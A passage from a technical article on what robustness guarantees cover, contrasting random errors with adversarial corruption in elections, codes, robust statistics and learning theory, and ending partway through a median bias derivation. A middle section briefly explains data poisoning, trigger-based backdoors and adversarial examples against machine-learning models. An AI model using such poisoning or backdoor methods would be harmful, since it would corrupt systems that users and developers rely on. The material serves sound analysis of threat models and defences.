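# Random corruption and deliberate attack: what guarantees about AI robustness cover

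## What a robustness guarantee says, and why it matters who causes the corruption

In statistics and machine learning, robustness is a method's ability to keep giving usable answers when some of its data is wrong. The data may be wrong because a sensor fails, a clerk mistypes a figure, fog blurs a camera image, or somebody who wants the system to fail feeds it false examples. A robustness guarantee is a theorem or test result that bounds how far the output will move as long as no more than a stated amount of the data is wrong. People use "robustness" for both errors that arise by chance and errors that an opponent picks to do the most harm, but a system that copes very well with the first kind can cope very badly with the second.

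Security engineers describe designing against accidents as programming Murphy's computer, and designing against a hostile opponent as programming Satan's computer. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* considers the second case for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify their users, where the opponent can alter the messages at will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, wrote that a secure program has to work "in the face of an intelligent and malicious adversary", and not only when random faults occur.

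One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows the difference between random corruption and deliberate attack. A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the card, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy at night. The encrypted PIN was not linked to the account number, so a thief with a card encoder put a victim's account number on his own card and withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN, without breaking the encryption. Even years of scratches and wear would almost never have produced such a card.

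### The parts of a guarantee

"Robust" on its own is an unfinished description. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that one has to name the thing that stays stable, the thing that changes, the range of changes and the amount of movement that one is willing to tolerate. When the changes may be hostile, one also has to describe the attacker. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Statisticians add an assumption about the data that nobody has touched. Together these come to five questions:

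- What may be corrupted: the training data, from which a model learns, or the input that it receives once it is in use?
- How much? The corruption rate, written ε, is the share of the data that has been altered or inserted. The corruption budget is the most that an attacker can change under the guarantee's assumptions, as a share, a number of items or a distance.
- Who chooses the corruption, and what do they know when they choose?
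- Which quantity does the guarantee protect, and how far may it move?
- What does the proof assume about the clean data?

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, what they know and how much they can corrupt. Many disputes over whether a system is robust arise because the two sides assume different threat models.

### An election with wrong ballots

Suppose 10,001 people vote and the winner leads by 6,001 to 4,000, but faulty machines misrecord some ballots. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) uses this set-up, in which each vote flips independently with the same probability. Let that probability be 0.3.

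On average the machines flip 3,000 ballots, nearly a third of the total. About 1,800 of them come from the winner's pile and 1,200 from the loser's, so most of the errors cancel. When each ballot flips with probability p, a lead of m votes shrinks on average to (1 − 2p)m, which here is 0.4 × 2,001, or about 800. The standard deviation, the typical distance between the lead and its average, is 2√(np(1 − p)) for n ballots, or about 92. The lead would have to fall almost nine standard deviations below its average to change the winner, and the odds against that are around a billion billion to one. Even at p = 0.45, when each recorded vote is close to a coin toss, the right candidate wins about 98% of the time.

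An attacker who changes ballots by hand can pick out votes for the winner and flip 1,001 of them. The count becomes 5,000 to 5,001, which reverses the result. The attacker changed 10% of the ballots, a third as many as the faulty machines spoiled without changing the result.

| Who changes the ballots | Ballots flipped | From the winner | From the loser | Winner's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
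| Faulty machines, p = 0.3 | about 3,000 | about 1,800 | about 1,200 | about 800 |
| An attacker who cannot see the votes | 1,001 | about 600 | about 400 | about 1,600 |
| An attacker who can see the votes | 1,001 | 1,001 | 0 | −1 |

The blind attacker in the middle row has the same budget and bad intentions as the attacker in the last row, but fails completely because he can't see the ballots. The attacker's powers matter too. One who could replace unseen ballots with votes for the loser, instead of flipping them, would need about 1,670 replacements on average, because two in five would land on ballots that already favoured the loser. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes a starker case, a voting rule that gives one voter great power if she knows how the majority of the others voted and none otherwise.

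This election has two guarantees. The first is that the winner stays the same however an attacker changes up to 1,000 ballots. It also covers accidental errors, but only up to 1,000, so it doesn't cover the 3,000 that the machines cause. The second is that the winner almost certainly stays the same if each ballot is flipped independently with probability 0.3. This guarantee covers far more errors, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can see the votes.

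Both depend on the size of the lead, which is an assumption about the clean data. Suppose instead that every voter had tossed a fair coin, so that the true result was usually close. Misrecording 30% of the ballots at random would then change the winner of a large election about 37% of the time. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) recounts that majority voting is the most stable against random corruption among a reasonable class of voting methods, so no sensible rule does much better. That result is about averages and does not extend to an attacker who chooses which ballots to misrecord.

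### Random and worst-case errors in a code

Communication engineers encountered the same gap around 1950. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip in transit. The code's rate is the share of transmitted bits that carries the message. *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) describes the two error models that the theory developed from. In Claude Shannon's model, the channel flips each bit at random with probability p. In Richard Hamming's model, any of the bits may flip, up to a maximum number.

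When bits flip at random with probability p, the best achievable rate is the channel's capacity, 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The capacity is 0.53 at p = 0.1, 0.19 at p = 0.25 and 0.12 at p = 0.3. It reaches zero only at p = 0.5, when the received bits are independent of the bits sent. Above p = 0.5 the channel carries information again, because the receiver can invert every bit.

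Worst-case flips are much more damaging. A codeword is the string of bits that stands for one message, and a receiver can undo every pattern of fewer than d/2 flips if any two codewords differ in at least d positions. To survive flips in a share p of the positions, the codewords must therefore differ in about a share 2p of them. If k of M codewords have a 1 in a given position, then k(M − k) pairs differ there, which is at most M²/4 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs. An average pair thus differs in at most a share M/(2(M − 1)) of the positions. This share falls towards one half as M grows, so the codewords of a large code cannot all differ from each other in much more than half the positions. The required share 2p reaches one half at p = 1/4, and from there on, as Alrabiah and Guruswami note, no code with a positive rate can correct all worst-case errors.

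Suppose two codewords of 1,000 bits differ in 500 places. If an attacker flips 250 of those 500 bits in one codeword, the received word is exactly halfway between the two, and the receiver can only guess which was sent. If the 250 flips are random, only about 125 of them fall where the codewords differ. The received word is then 250 flips from the right codeword and about 500 from the wrong one, so the receiver can easily tell which was sent. *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability* (2021) describes the gap as a factor of two in the number of correctable errors.

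The words "positive rate" matter. If a sender repeats a single bit 1,000 times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the message survives any 499 flips. But the rate is one in a thousand, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows.

As with the ballots, the damage here comes from the attacker seeing the data, not from hostility alone. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) considers an attacker who knows the code and the message but must fix the flips in advance, without knowing the random choices the sender makes while encoding. Against that attacker, the paper constructs efficient codes whose rate approaches 1 − h(p), the same as for random flips. But if the channel can see each bit as it passes, even with no memory of earlier bits, no single code can give reliable unique decoding at a positive rate against every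 such channel once p exceeds a quarter.

Weakening the guarantee can also restore the higher rate. In list decoding, the receiver returns a short list of candidate messages that includes the right one. Such codes exist at every rate below 1 − h(p), even when the flips are worst-case. The attacker is as strong as before, but the code now guarantees only that the message is on the list, not that the receiver can identify it.

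*Unique Decoding of Reed-Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (2025) points out that random errors are a special case of adversarial ones for the same number of errors. A worst-case guarantee therefore also covers random errors within its budget. A guarantee against random errors does not carry over to adversarial ones, and it may not even cover all natural errors, because it usually assumes a particular kind of randomness. Guruswami and Smith mention codes that work at nearly full capacity when bit flips are independent but "fail miserably" when the flips come in long bursts, which can happen without an attacker.

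### Robust statistics already allows an attacker

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some data are bad, covers deliberate attack as well as random noise. Readers often associate it only with noise, partly because terms like "outliers" and "contamination" suggest accidents. In the model that Diakonikolas and Kane use throughout their survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), an adversary inspects the sample and replaces up to a share ε of the points with arbitrary ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) likewise treats the source of the bad data as potentially adversarial. Models differ in whether the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, though *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that enough extra data can make up for that difference.

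Suppose 10,000 measurements come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. An attacker who replaces one of them with a million shifts the average by about 100. The median is much harder to move. The best attack with 1,000 replacements moves points from below the median to far above it. The new median is where the 60th percentile of the clean data was, about 0.25 standard deviations too high, whether the false points are at ten or at ten billion.

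The guarantee covers deliberate attack, but only if the corruption rate stays below one half and the clean data are well behaved. It protects only the centre of the data, so a single false point can still set the maximum. To show how badly behaved data can cause failure, Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution in which a share ε of the points sits exactly at the mean and no other value ever repeats. With clean data, one can find the mean by waiting for a value to occur twice. An adversary who can corrupt a share ε of the data can delete those points, leaving no information about the mean.

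More data does not solve the problem either. In ordinary statistics, the error of an estimate shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Here, an adversary can add different outliers to two bell curves whose centres are a distance proportional to ε apart and make the two mixtures identical, so no amount of data is enough to distinguish them. Weaker adversaries cannot do this. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to data, *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that the error can vanish even when most of the data are outliers, provided the outliers are oblivious, meaning they are placed without regard to the data.

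### Attacks on training data and on inputs

An attacker can interfere with the data a machine-learning model learns from, which is called a training-time attack, or change the inputs to the finished model, which is called a test-time attack.

Data poisoning means altering or inserting training data to change the trained model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker fills spam with words from ordinary mail. A filter that trains on those messages starts to treat ordinary mail as spam. In targeted poisoning, a narrower form, the attacker tries to change the model's answer on one chosen input.

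A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small square of white pixels in an image. The attacker usually needs access during training to plant the behaviour, and again later to show the model the trigger. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong, and making one requires no access to training. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs.

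*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines two kinds of robustness to changes in a model's inputs. Let f be an image classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Robustness to common corruptions such as fog or blur is the average E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)] over corruptions c, weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is the minimum, min P(f(x + δ) = y), over every change δ smaller than a budget b. Suppose there are 100 equally common corruptions, and the classifier gets every image wrong under one of them and every image right under the other 99. The average is 99%, but the minimum is zero if that one corruption fits within the budget.

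Targeted poisoning and backdoors instead exploit the choice of which quantity the guarantee protects. In the election, an attacker who can change 1,000 ballots cannot change the national winner, but changing six is enough to reverse a precinct that voted 30 to 20. A model's average accuracy is like the national count, and its answer on one rare input is like the precinct. A proof that poisoning cannot change the average much may be correct and still not prevent an attacker from changing that one answer.

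Proofs of any kind are scarce here. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind on which cryptographers often rely, and that many defences are in use because they appear to work. Someone who must judge whether a given guarantee covers deliberate attack can take the checks in this order:

1. Establish who chooses the corruption and what they know.
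2. Read the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.
3. Turn the breakdown point into a bound on data poisoning.
4. Check whether the bound counts a share or a number, and whether it covers rare inputs.
5. Read any test with random noise as a test with random noise.
6. See whether the developers have turned noise into a guarantee against attack.
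7. Test against an attacker who knows the defence.
8. Check whether training itself selects the errors.
9. Write a safety claim no wider than the guarantee supports.

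## Establishing who chooses the corruption and what they know

A claim that a learner tolerates "10% corrupted data" leaves out how the data was corrupted. Learning theorists and statisticians use several standard models of corruption, and the choice between them can matter more than the percentage. Under a common cryptographic assumption, practical learners for some problems can withstand one kind of corruption at a hundred times the rate at which another kind defeats them.

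### Five standard models

Suppose a spam filter learns from 10,000 labelled emails, and the corruption rate ε is 10%. The clean emails are independent draws from a distribution D, which pairs each email with its correct label. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the models are:

- Random label flips, the model of Angluin and Laird (1988) in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Each label reverses with probability ε, independently of everything else, and the email itself stays genuine. For example, a tired clerk ticks the wrong box on one email in ten.
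- Huber contamination, after the statistician Peter Huber. The emails are independent draws from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. The attacker chooses E knowing D and the learning algorithm, but not the sample. For example, one email in ten comes from a program that the attacker wrote beforehand.
- Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each email has an independent probability ε of falling into the attacker's hands, and the attacker can replace it with anything. They know D, the state of the algorithm and every earlier email. For example, the attacker controls a random tenth of the slots in a mail feed and reads the feed as it goes.
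- Total-variation contamination. The attacker swaps D for another distribution, under which no event's probability differs by more than ε from what it was. In effect they remove a share ε of D and put something else in its place, without seeing the sample. For example, the attacker arranges in advance that invoices, a tenth of all mail, never arrive and forgeries do.
- Nasty noise, from Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz's *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999), which statisticians call strong contamination. The attacker reads the whole sample, picks any share ε of it and replaces those emails with anything. For example, an employee with write access to the finished dataset goes through all 10,000 emails and rewrites the 1,000 that matter most.

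Random flips are a case of the Huber model in which E is D with its labels reversed. A malicious attacker or a total-variation attacker can do anything a Huber attacker can, and a nasty attacker can imitate all of them. Neither malicious noise nor total-variation contamination is clearly stronger than the other, because a malicious attacker can react to earlier emails but can't choose which genuine ones are removed, while a total-variation attacker can choose what to remove but must do so without seeing the emails.

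A sample-oblivious adversary fixes the corruption before the data are drawn, while a sample-adaptive adversary sees the drawn data first. Huber and total-variation attackers are sample-oblivious, nasty attackers are sample-adaptive, and malicious attackers are somewhere in between. So the models differ in two powers, seeing the data and choosing which good data to remove, and their effects are easy to confuse.

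### How much error each model forces

A learner can average random flips away if the flip rate ε is below one half. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on a share d of clean emails. It disagrees with a noisy label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label has flipped. It therefore disagrees with a share d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε of the labels, which equals ε + d(1 − 2ε). A perfect rule disagrees with a share ε, and every other rule disagrees with more. The learner can therefore pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, provided it has enough data to detect the difference.

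When ε is 30%, a rule that is wrong on 10% of emails disagrees with 34% of the labels, while the perfect rule disagrees with 30%. By Angluin and Laird's argument, 2 ln(2N/δ)/(α(1 − 2ε))² examples are enough to find a rule with error at most α among N candidates, with at most a probability δ of failure. For 1,000 candidates, α = 10% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 13,000 examples when ε is 30% and about 212,000 when ε is 45%. More noise increases the number of examples needed, but with enough examples the error can still be made as small as desired.

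All of this assumes that the clerk's mistakes are unrelated to the content of the emails. A clerk who labels every invoice as spam may also mislabel only 10% of the emails, but the filter then learns that invoices are spam.

An attacker defeats the averaging by concentrating the errors in the same way. Suppose the clean mail includes many identical copies of a form letter, and the learner has to find out whether the letter is spam. Under malicious noise, about 9,000 of the 10,000 emails stay genuine. If the letter makes up one ninth of clean mail, about 1,000 of those are copies of it, and the attacker uses the other 1,000 slots to send the same letter with the wrong label. The learner sees equal numbers marked "spam" and "not spam", whichever label is correct, and more data will not break the tie. A deterministic rule has to give every copy the same label, so in one of the two cases it is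 wrong on 11.1% of clean mail. In general, the tie occurs when the letter's share s of clean mail satisfies s(1 − ε) = ε, which gives an error of ε/(1 − ε).

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove this limit for nearly every class of rules, regardless of the learner's computing power or how much data it has. Their proof also uses two possible truths that produce identical data. They state the result as a limit on the malicious noise rate, which must be below α/(1 + α) for the error to be below α. Accuracy of 90% therefore requires less than about 10% corruption. They also show that random misclassification has the same limit if the learner uses only positive examples (only spam, say), so even the averaging argument depends on the learner seeing both positive and negative examples.

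A nasty attacker can do nearly twice as much damage. If the form letter makes up 20% of the mail, the sample contains about 2,000 copies, and the attacker relabels 1,000 of them. Right and wrong labels are tied again, but now the rule may be wrong on 20% of clean mail, or 2ε. Each change has twice the effect because it adds a wrong label and removes a right one.

Seeing the sample doesn't help either attack. A total-variation attacker could arrange the 20% tie in advance, and a Huber attacker could produce the 11.1% tie without reading any emails. The deciding factor here is whether the attacker can remove correct copies of the letter.

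The two figures apply to deterministic rules. A rule that tosses a coin for each copy of the letter would be wrong on only half of them. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that randomized rules can improve on both limits. They add that, with unlimited computing time, a brute-force search for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples reduces the error to a constant multiple of ε under either model.

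The error also depends on which parts of an example the attacker can change. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies fitting a linear relation when the attacker can corrupt the measured responses but not the inputs. If the attacker can corrupt both, the error never falls below a constant times σε, where σ is the ordinary noise in the responses. With clean inputs, the error can fall to zero as the data grow, because the learner can concentrate on points with large inputs, where a false response tilts the fit less. With n points in p dimensions, however, this lowers the σε limit by a factor of only about √ln(nε²/p), so at ε = 10% a million points per dimension reduce it about threefold. The paper also gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve even this reduction in high dimensions.

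### What seeing the sample is worth

In the election with wrong ballots, an attacker who could see the votes won easily, while one who couldn't failed. The difference is often smaller in learning from samples, because the learner can hide which part of the data it will use.

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked whether a sample-adaptive adversary is stronger than a sample-oblivious one that can make the same kinds of change. They proved that the two are equivalent if the adversary only adds data, or if the algorithm uses its data only to compute averages. Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant then proved the equivalence for every algorithm and every standard kind of corruption in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*.

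Their construction starts with an algorithm that needs n examples and works against the sample-oblivious adversary. The sample-adaptive adversary corrupts a much larger sample of m examples, and the algorithm then runs on n of them picked at random. The attacker has seen all m examples but can't know which n the algorithm will use, so any corruption that exploits accidental patterns in the sample is mostly ineffective.

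Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the attacker can change half of them. An adaptive attacker looks at the tosses and changes the less common result to match the other. All m tosses are then equally likely to be all heads or all tails. Subsampling does not undo this, since any tosses the algorithm picks will still match. No single sample-oblivious plan has the same effect, because it produces independent tosses from one fixed distribution. But an oblivious attacker can toss a coin beforehand to choose between "all heads" and "all tails". Blanc and Valiant prove that after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to some random mixture of oblivious attacks. An algorithm that withstands each oblivious attack also withstands a random choice among them.

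The theorem requires the larger sample to have a size m of order n⁴(ln k)²/δ⁴, where n is the number of examples the algorithm runs on, δ is the largest permitted difference in the probability of any outcome, and k is the number of values the attacker can give to one example. If the attacker can only delete examples or flip yes-or-no labels, k is 2. If they can replace an example with anything, k is the number of possible examples. For n = 100, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, the formula gives about 500 billion examples, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. Collecting that many to run an algorithm on 100 of them is impractical. However, the formula is only an upper bound, and the number actually needed may be far lower.

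Some increase in the amount of data needed is unavoidable when the attacker can see the data. Suppose we want to estimate how many different serial numbers are in circulation, all equally common, from 3,000 random draws. If there are a million numbers, about 4 or 5 pairs of draws will match, and if there are 250,000, about 18 will. An adaptive attacker, who sees the draws, can delete one from each matching pair. This removes less than 1% of the data but leaves no repeats, so the two cases look the same. An oblivious attacker, who must choose the corruption before the draws are made, can't know which numbers will repeat. Blanc and Valiant show that with N possible values, about √N draws are enough against oblivious deletion, while about N are necessary against adaptive deletion, ignoring logarithmic factors.

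In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues found a gap between oblivious and adaptive attackers in a more standard problem. The task is to decide, from sample points, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction is centred at the origin or at least a given distance away. In 10,000 dimensions, with a distance of 0.01 and just under 1% of the points corrupted, about a million points are enough against an oblivious attacker, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is the same number as with clean data. An adaptive attacker raises the requirement to about 100 million, the oblivious number to the power 4/3.

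A rough calculation shows why the extra points are needed. The obvious test adds up all the points and checks whether the sum is suspiciously long. Even if the centre is at the origin, the sum S of n clean points has a length of about √(nd), in a random direction. The inner product of an ordinary point with S has a size of about √(nd) and is equally likely to be positive or negative. An attacker who knows S can supply εn ordinary-looking points whose inner products with S are all positive, which adds about 2εn√(nd) to the squared length of the sum. A real shift of the centre adds n²Δ², which is larger only if n is more than about 4dε²/Δ⁴. Apart from the factor of 4, this is the term that Canonne and colleagues give for the adaptive case. An attacker who doesn't know S can't pick points this way, because they can't tell which ones have a positive inner product with it.

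The gap remains even if the adaptive attacker can only add points, so it comes from seeing the data. But there is no gap in the closely related problem of estimating the centre, and it seems to disappear for efficient algorithms, which appear to need the larger number of points against either attacker. An increase from n to n^(4/3) is well within the n⁴ that the equivalence theorem allows.

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a class of distributions where the gap is infinite. A finite sample is enough to learn any distribution in the class when an oblivious attacker adds points, but no finite sample is enough when the attacker is adaptive. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because their distributions have no limit on the number of possible values, so ln k is infinite and the formula gives no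 finite m. Lechner et al. describe their problem as somewhat contrived. Data on a computer can take only finitely many values, so for most practical purposes the fourth power is the bigger concern.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study the simplest statistical decision, telling which of two known distributions produced the data. They find that seeing the sample gives an attacker very little advantage. An adaptive attacker with a corruption rate of 10% increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor compared with an oblivious one at, say, 10.1%. They also show that for some pairs of distributions, a small increase in the corruption rate ε greatly increases the number of samples needed. If the designer has set the usual optimal test for a rate slightly below the true one, the test can fail completely,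 with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing.

### What choosing the missing data is worth

The power to remove good data is more dangerous, at least for learners that have to run in a reasonable time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues compare malicious noise with nasty noise for such learners and reach opposite conclusions depending on what the learner may assume about D.

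Malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent if the learner has to work for every distribution. An efficient learner with error α at malicious noise rate ε can be converted into an efficient learner with error at most 1.01(α(1 − ε) + ε) at the same rate of nasty noise. If α is ε/(1 − ε), the best a deterministic rule can do under malicious noise, this bound is 2.02ε, almost exactly the best such a rule can do under nasty noise.

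The proof splits the nasty attack into removing a share ε of the good data and adding an equal amount of bad data. The learner already tolerates added bad data. Removing part of the distribution D leaves another distribution with correct labels, and a learner that works for every distribution also works for that one. It has error α on the part that remains and, at worst, gets everything wrong on the part that was removed. Subsampling then handles the attacker's ability to see the data.

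This argument fails if the learner works only for one particular D. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If they do, then for any ratio r, however large, there is a learning problem with uniformly distributed inputs that an efficient learner can solve to high accuracy at some malicious rate ε. At a nasty rate of ε/r, no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy on that problem, where random guessing gets 50%.

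In this problem, the labels on some of the inputs give an encoded version of a secret key, with each bit repeated many times. The labels on the rest look random to anyone without the key. A malicious attacker can't choose to delete the examples that show a bit correctly, so they can at most add examples that contradict it. The learner detects the contradiction and treats the bit as missing. A nasty attacker can replace the correct examples, which turns a 1 into a 0 and leaves no sign of tampering.

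Blanc, Huang and colleagues use an encoding in which every codeword has very few 1s. A nasty attacker can afford to turn all of them into 0s, and the all-zero string that remains carries no information about the key. The same encoding allows a learner to draw up a short list of candidates even if a large share of the bits is missing, and to find the right one by trying each on the other labels. (The example would not work if the learner had to handle every distribution, because a distribution could simply leave out the inputs that spell out the key.)

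This is consistent with the theorem about seeing the sample, which compares adversaries who can make the same changes and differ only in when they choose them. The theorem shows that nasty noise is equivalent to total-variation contamination, and malicious noise to Huber contamination. Nasty and malicious noise allow different changes, because only the nasty attacker chooses which good examples to remove.

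The gap between malicious and nasty noise tolerance is only a factor of two for one natural kind of learner, which ignores contradictory examples. Its output stays the same if somebody adds the same input twice, once with each label. A malicious attacker can therefore cancel a genuine example by adding the same input with the opposite label, but needs another addition to insert a false example. Two malicious changes then have the same effect as one nasty change, so an efficient learner of this kind that tolerates 10% malicious noise yields one that tolerates nearly 5% nasty noise.

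In practice, the distinction is roughly between contributing data and editing it. Someone who posts web pages for a crawler to find can add to a training set but usually can't remove other people's pages from it. An employee with write access can do both. A guarantee for Huber or malicious noise may cover the person posting pages but not the employee.

### Whether secrecy protects training data

In the equivalence theorem, the learner can collect more data to compensate for what the attacker has seen. If the amount of data is fixed, keeping it secret can help a great deal. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* for feature selection, the task of finding which of many measurements, such as genes, are relevant to an outcome. Their learner is LASSO, a method that fits a linear formula with a penalty on large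 coefficients, which makes most coefficients exactly zero. The attacker adds k false examples of limited size and succeeds if the set of non-zero coefficients changes.

A data-oblivious attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution, and lacks only the actual sample. For any k and any two probabilities, one low and one high, there is a problem where no data-oblivious attacker wins with more than the low probability, but a data-aware attacker, who also sees the sample, wins with at least the high one.

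The data-aware attacker has the advantage because some irrelevant features may correlate with the outcome by chance. Suppose there are 500,000 irrelevant features, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of correlating closely enough that k false examples would make the formula include it. The chance that at least one feature is vulnerable is over 99%. An attacker with the data can find it, while one without the data has to guess, with a one in 100,000 chance of success. Spreading the false examples over many features doesn't help this second attacker, because the limit on the examples' size leaves too little weight for each feature.

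Deng and colleagues also tested attackers who see part of the data. In a simulation with 300 examples and 500,000 features, an attacker who had seen none of the data needed far more false examples on average than one who had seen all of it. Results were similar on two gene datasets with fewer than 200 patients each, where even an attacker who had seen half the data could not identify the most vulnerable feature. On MNIST, a much less noisy set of handwritten digits, the number of false examples needed fell faster as the attacker saw more.

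Keeping the training data secret is a legitimate defence when, for example, several hospitals train a model jointly without showing each other their records. It is a poor defence for a model trained on public web pages, and a guarantee that depends on secrecy no longer applies once the data leak.

### Questions to ask of a stated guarantee

- Does chance or an attacker decide which examples go bad? If it is chance, does the proof need the errors to be independent of each other and of the content?
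- Can the attacker make good examples disappear, or only add bad ones?
- Does the attacker see the data before choosing the corruption? If the guarantee assumes not, who has had access to the data?
- Can the attacker change the labels, the inputs or both?
- What happens if the true corruption rate is slightly higher than the stated one?
- Does the guarantee hold for every clean distribution, and for an algorithm that somebody could actually run?

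Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, prove a guarantee that does well on most of these. It covers the standard algorithms for building decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no splits. It holds against nasty noise and for any clean distribution, as long as each split does better than guessing by a margin γ. The tree then reaches an error of at most α if the corruption rate ε is below a constant times αγ. For α = 10% and γ = 0.1, that allows a corruption rate in the region of 1%.

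The theorem guarantees this error for a tree whose size is exponential in 1/(γ²α²), which here is e^(10,000c) for some constant c. Unless c is tiny, no computer could store such a tree. A much smaller tree may well withstand the same attack, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

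## Reading a breakdown point

When the corrupted share of the data is below an estimate's breakdown point, even an attacker who has seen the whole sample cannot push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, but the error can still be large. An estimate with a breakdown point of 50% can be one standard deviation off when 40% of the data is corrupted. In data with thousands of dimensions, it can be many standard deviations off at 10% corruption.

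In 1960 the statistician John Tukey pointed out that some standard methods go badly wrong when the data depart from their assumptions by amounts too small to notice. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls this Tukey's most decisive contribution to robust statistics. In 1964 Huber introduced the contamination model now named after him and used it to find the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis defined the breakdown point and the influence function, which measures the effect of a tiny amount of corruption. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he wanted a simple indication of how far one could extrapolate from tiny amounts of corruption to larger ones. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber published a simplified version of the breakdown point for finite samples.

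### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the finite-sample definition. Take a sample x of n points and an estimate T. The breakdown point is

ε* = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞},

where the supremum runs over every sample y that differs from x in at most k points. In words, it is the smallest number of replacements that gives the attacker unlimited control, divided by n.

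Corrupting one point is enough to make the mean break down. Replacing a point x₁ with y changes the mean of n points by (y − x₁)/n, which grows without limit as y grows. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, or 0.01% for 10,000 points.

A trimmed mean drops the g smallest and g largest of n values and averages the rest. If an attacker replaces g points, at most g values can lie above the largest genuine one, and trimming removes them all. The same happens at the lower end, so every value that remains is within the range of the genuine data. If the attacker replaces g + 1 points and puts them all at one end, one survives and can move the average by any amount, so the breakdown point is (g + 1)/n. If we drop 1,000 values from each end of a sample of 10,000, the trimmed mean breaks down at 1,001 false points, just over 10%.

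The median trims away everything except the middle value. If an attacker replaces 5,000 points in a sample of 10,001, most of the points are still genuine, so the median stays within their range. With one more replacement, the attacker holds the majority and can move the median as far as they like. The breakdown point is therefore one half, apart from rounding.

An estimate is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every point adds the same constant to the estimate. No such estimate can withstand the corruption of half the sample. Suppose an attacker keeps half the sample and replaces the other half with a copy of the first, shifted up by a distance λ. They could instead have shifted the copy down by λ. The two corrupted samples are identical apart from a shift of λ, so their estimates differ by λ, and at least one of them is λ/2 or more away from the original estimate. The attacker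 can choose any λ, so they can move the estimate as far as they like.

Without this condition, a breakdown point of 100% is easy to get. Davies and Gather get one by clipping an estimate to the range from −n to n, where n is the number of data points. With 10,000 points, the clipped mean can't go beyond 10,000 in either direction, so formally it never breaks down. But a single false value of 100 million is enough to move it from about zero to about 10,000. Many AI outputs, such as probabilities, already have a fixed range. Their error can't be infinite, so a high breakdown point is not evidence of robustness.

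### How wrong an estimate can be before it breaks down

The maximum bias B(ε) is the largest error that an attacker can cause at corruption rate ε when there is so much data that sampling error is negligible. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) explains that the breakdown point is only the rate at which B(ε) goes to infinity. At lower rates, B(ε) gives the size of the worst error.

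For the median of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the curve takes a few lines to derive. Under Huber contamination, where the attacker adds false points without seeing the sample, the worst attack puts them all far to one side, say the right. Half of all the data must lie to the left of the new median b, and everything there is clean. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then (1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, so

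b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Under strong contamination, the attacker can also choose which genuine points to replace and takes them from the left, so the condition becomes Φ(b/σ) − ε = 1/2.

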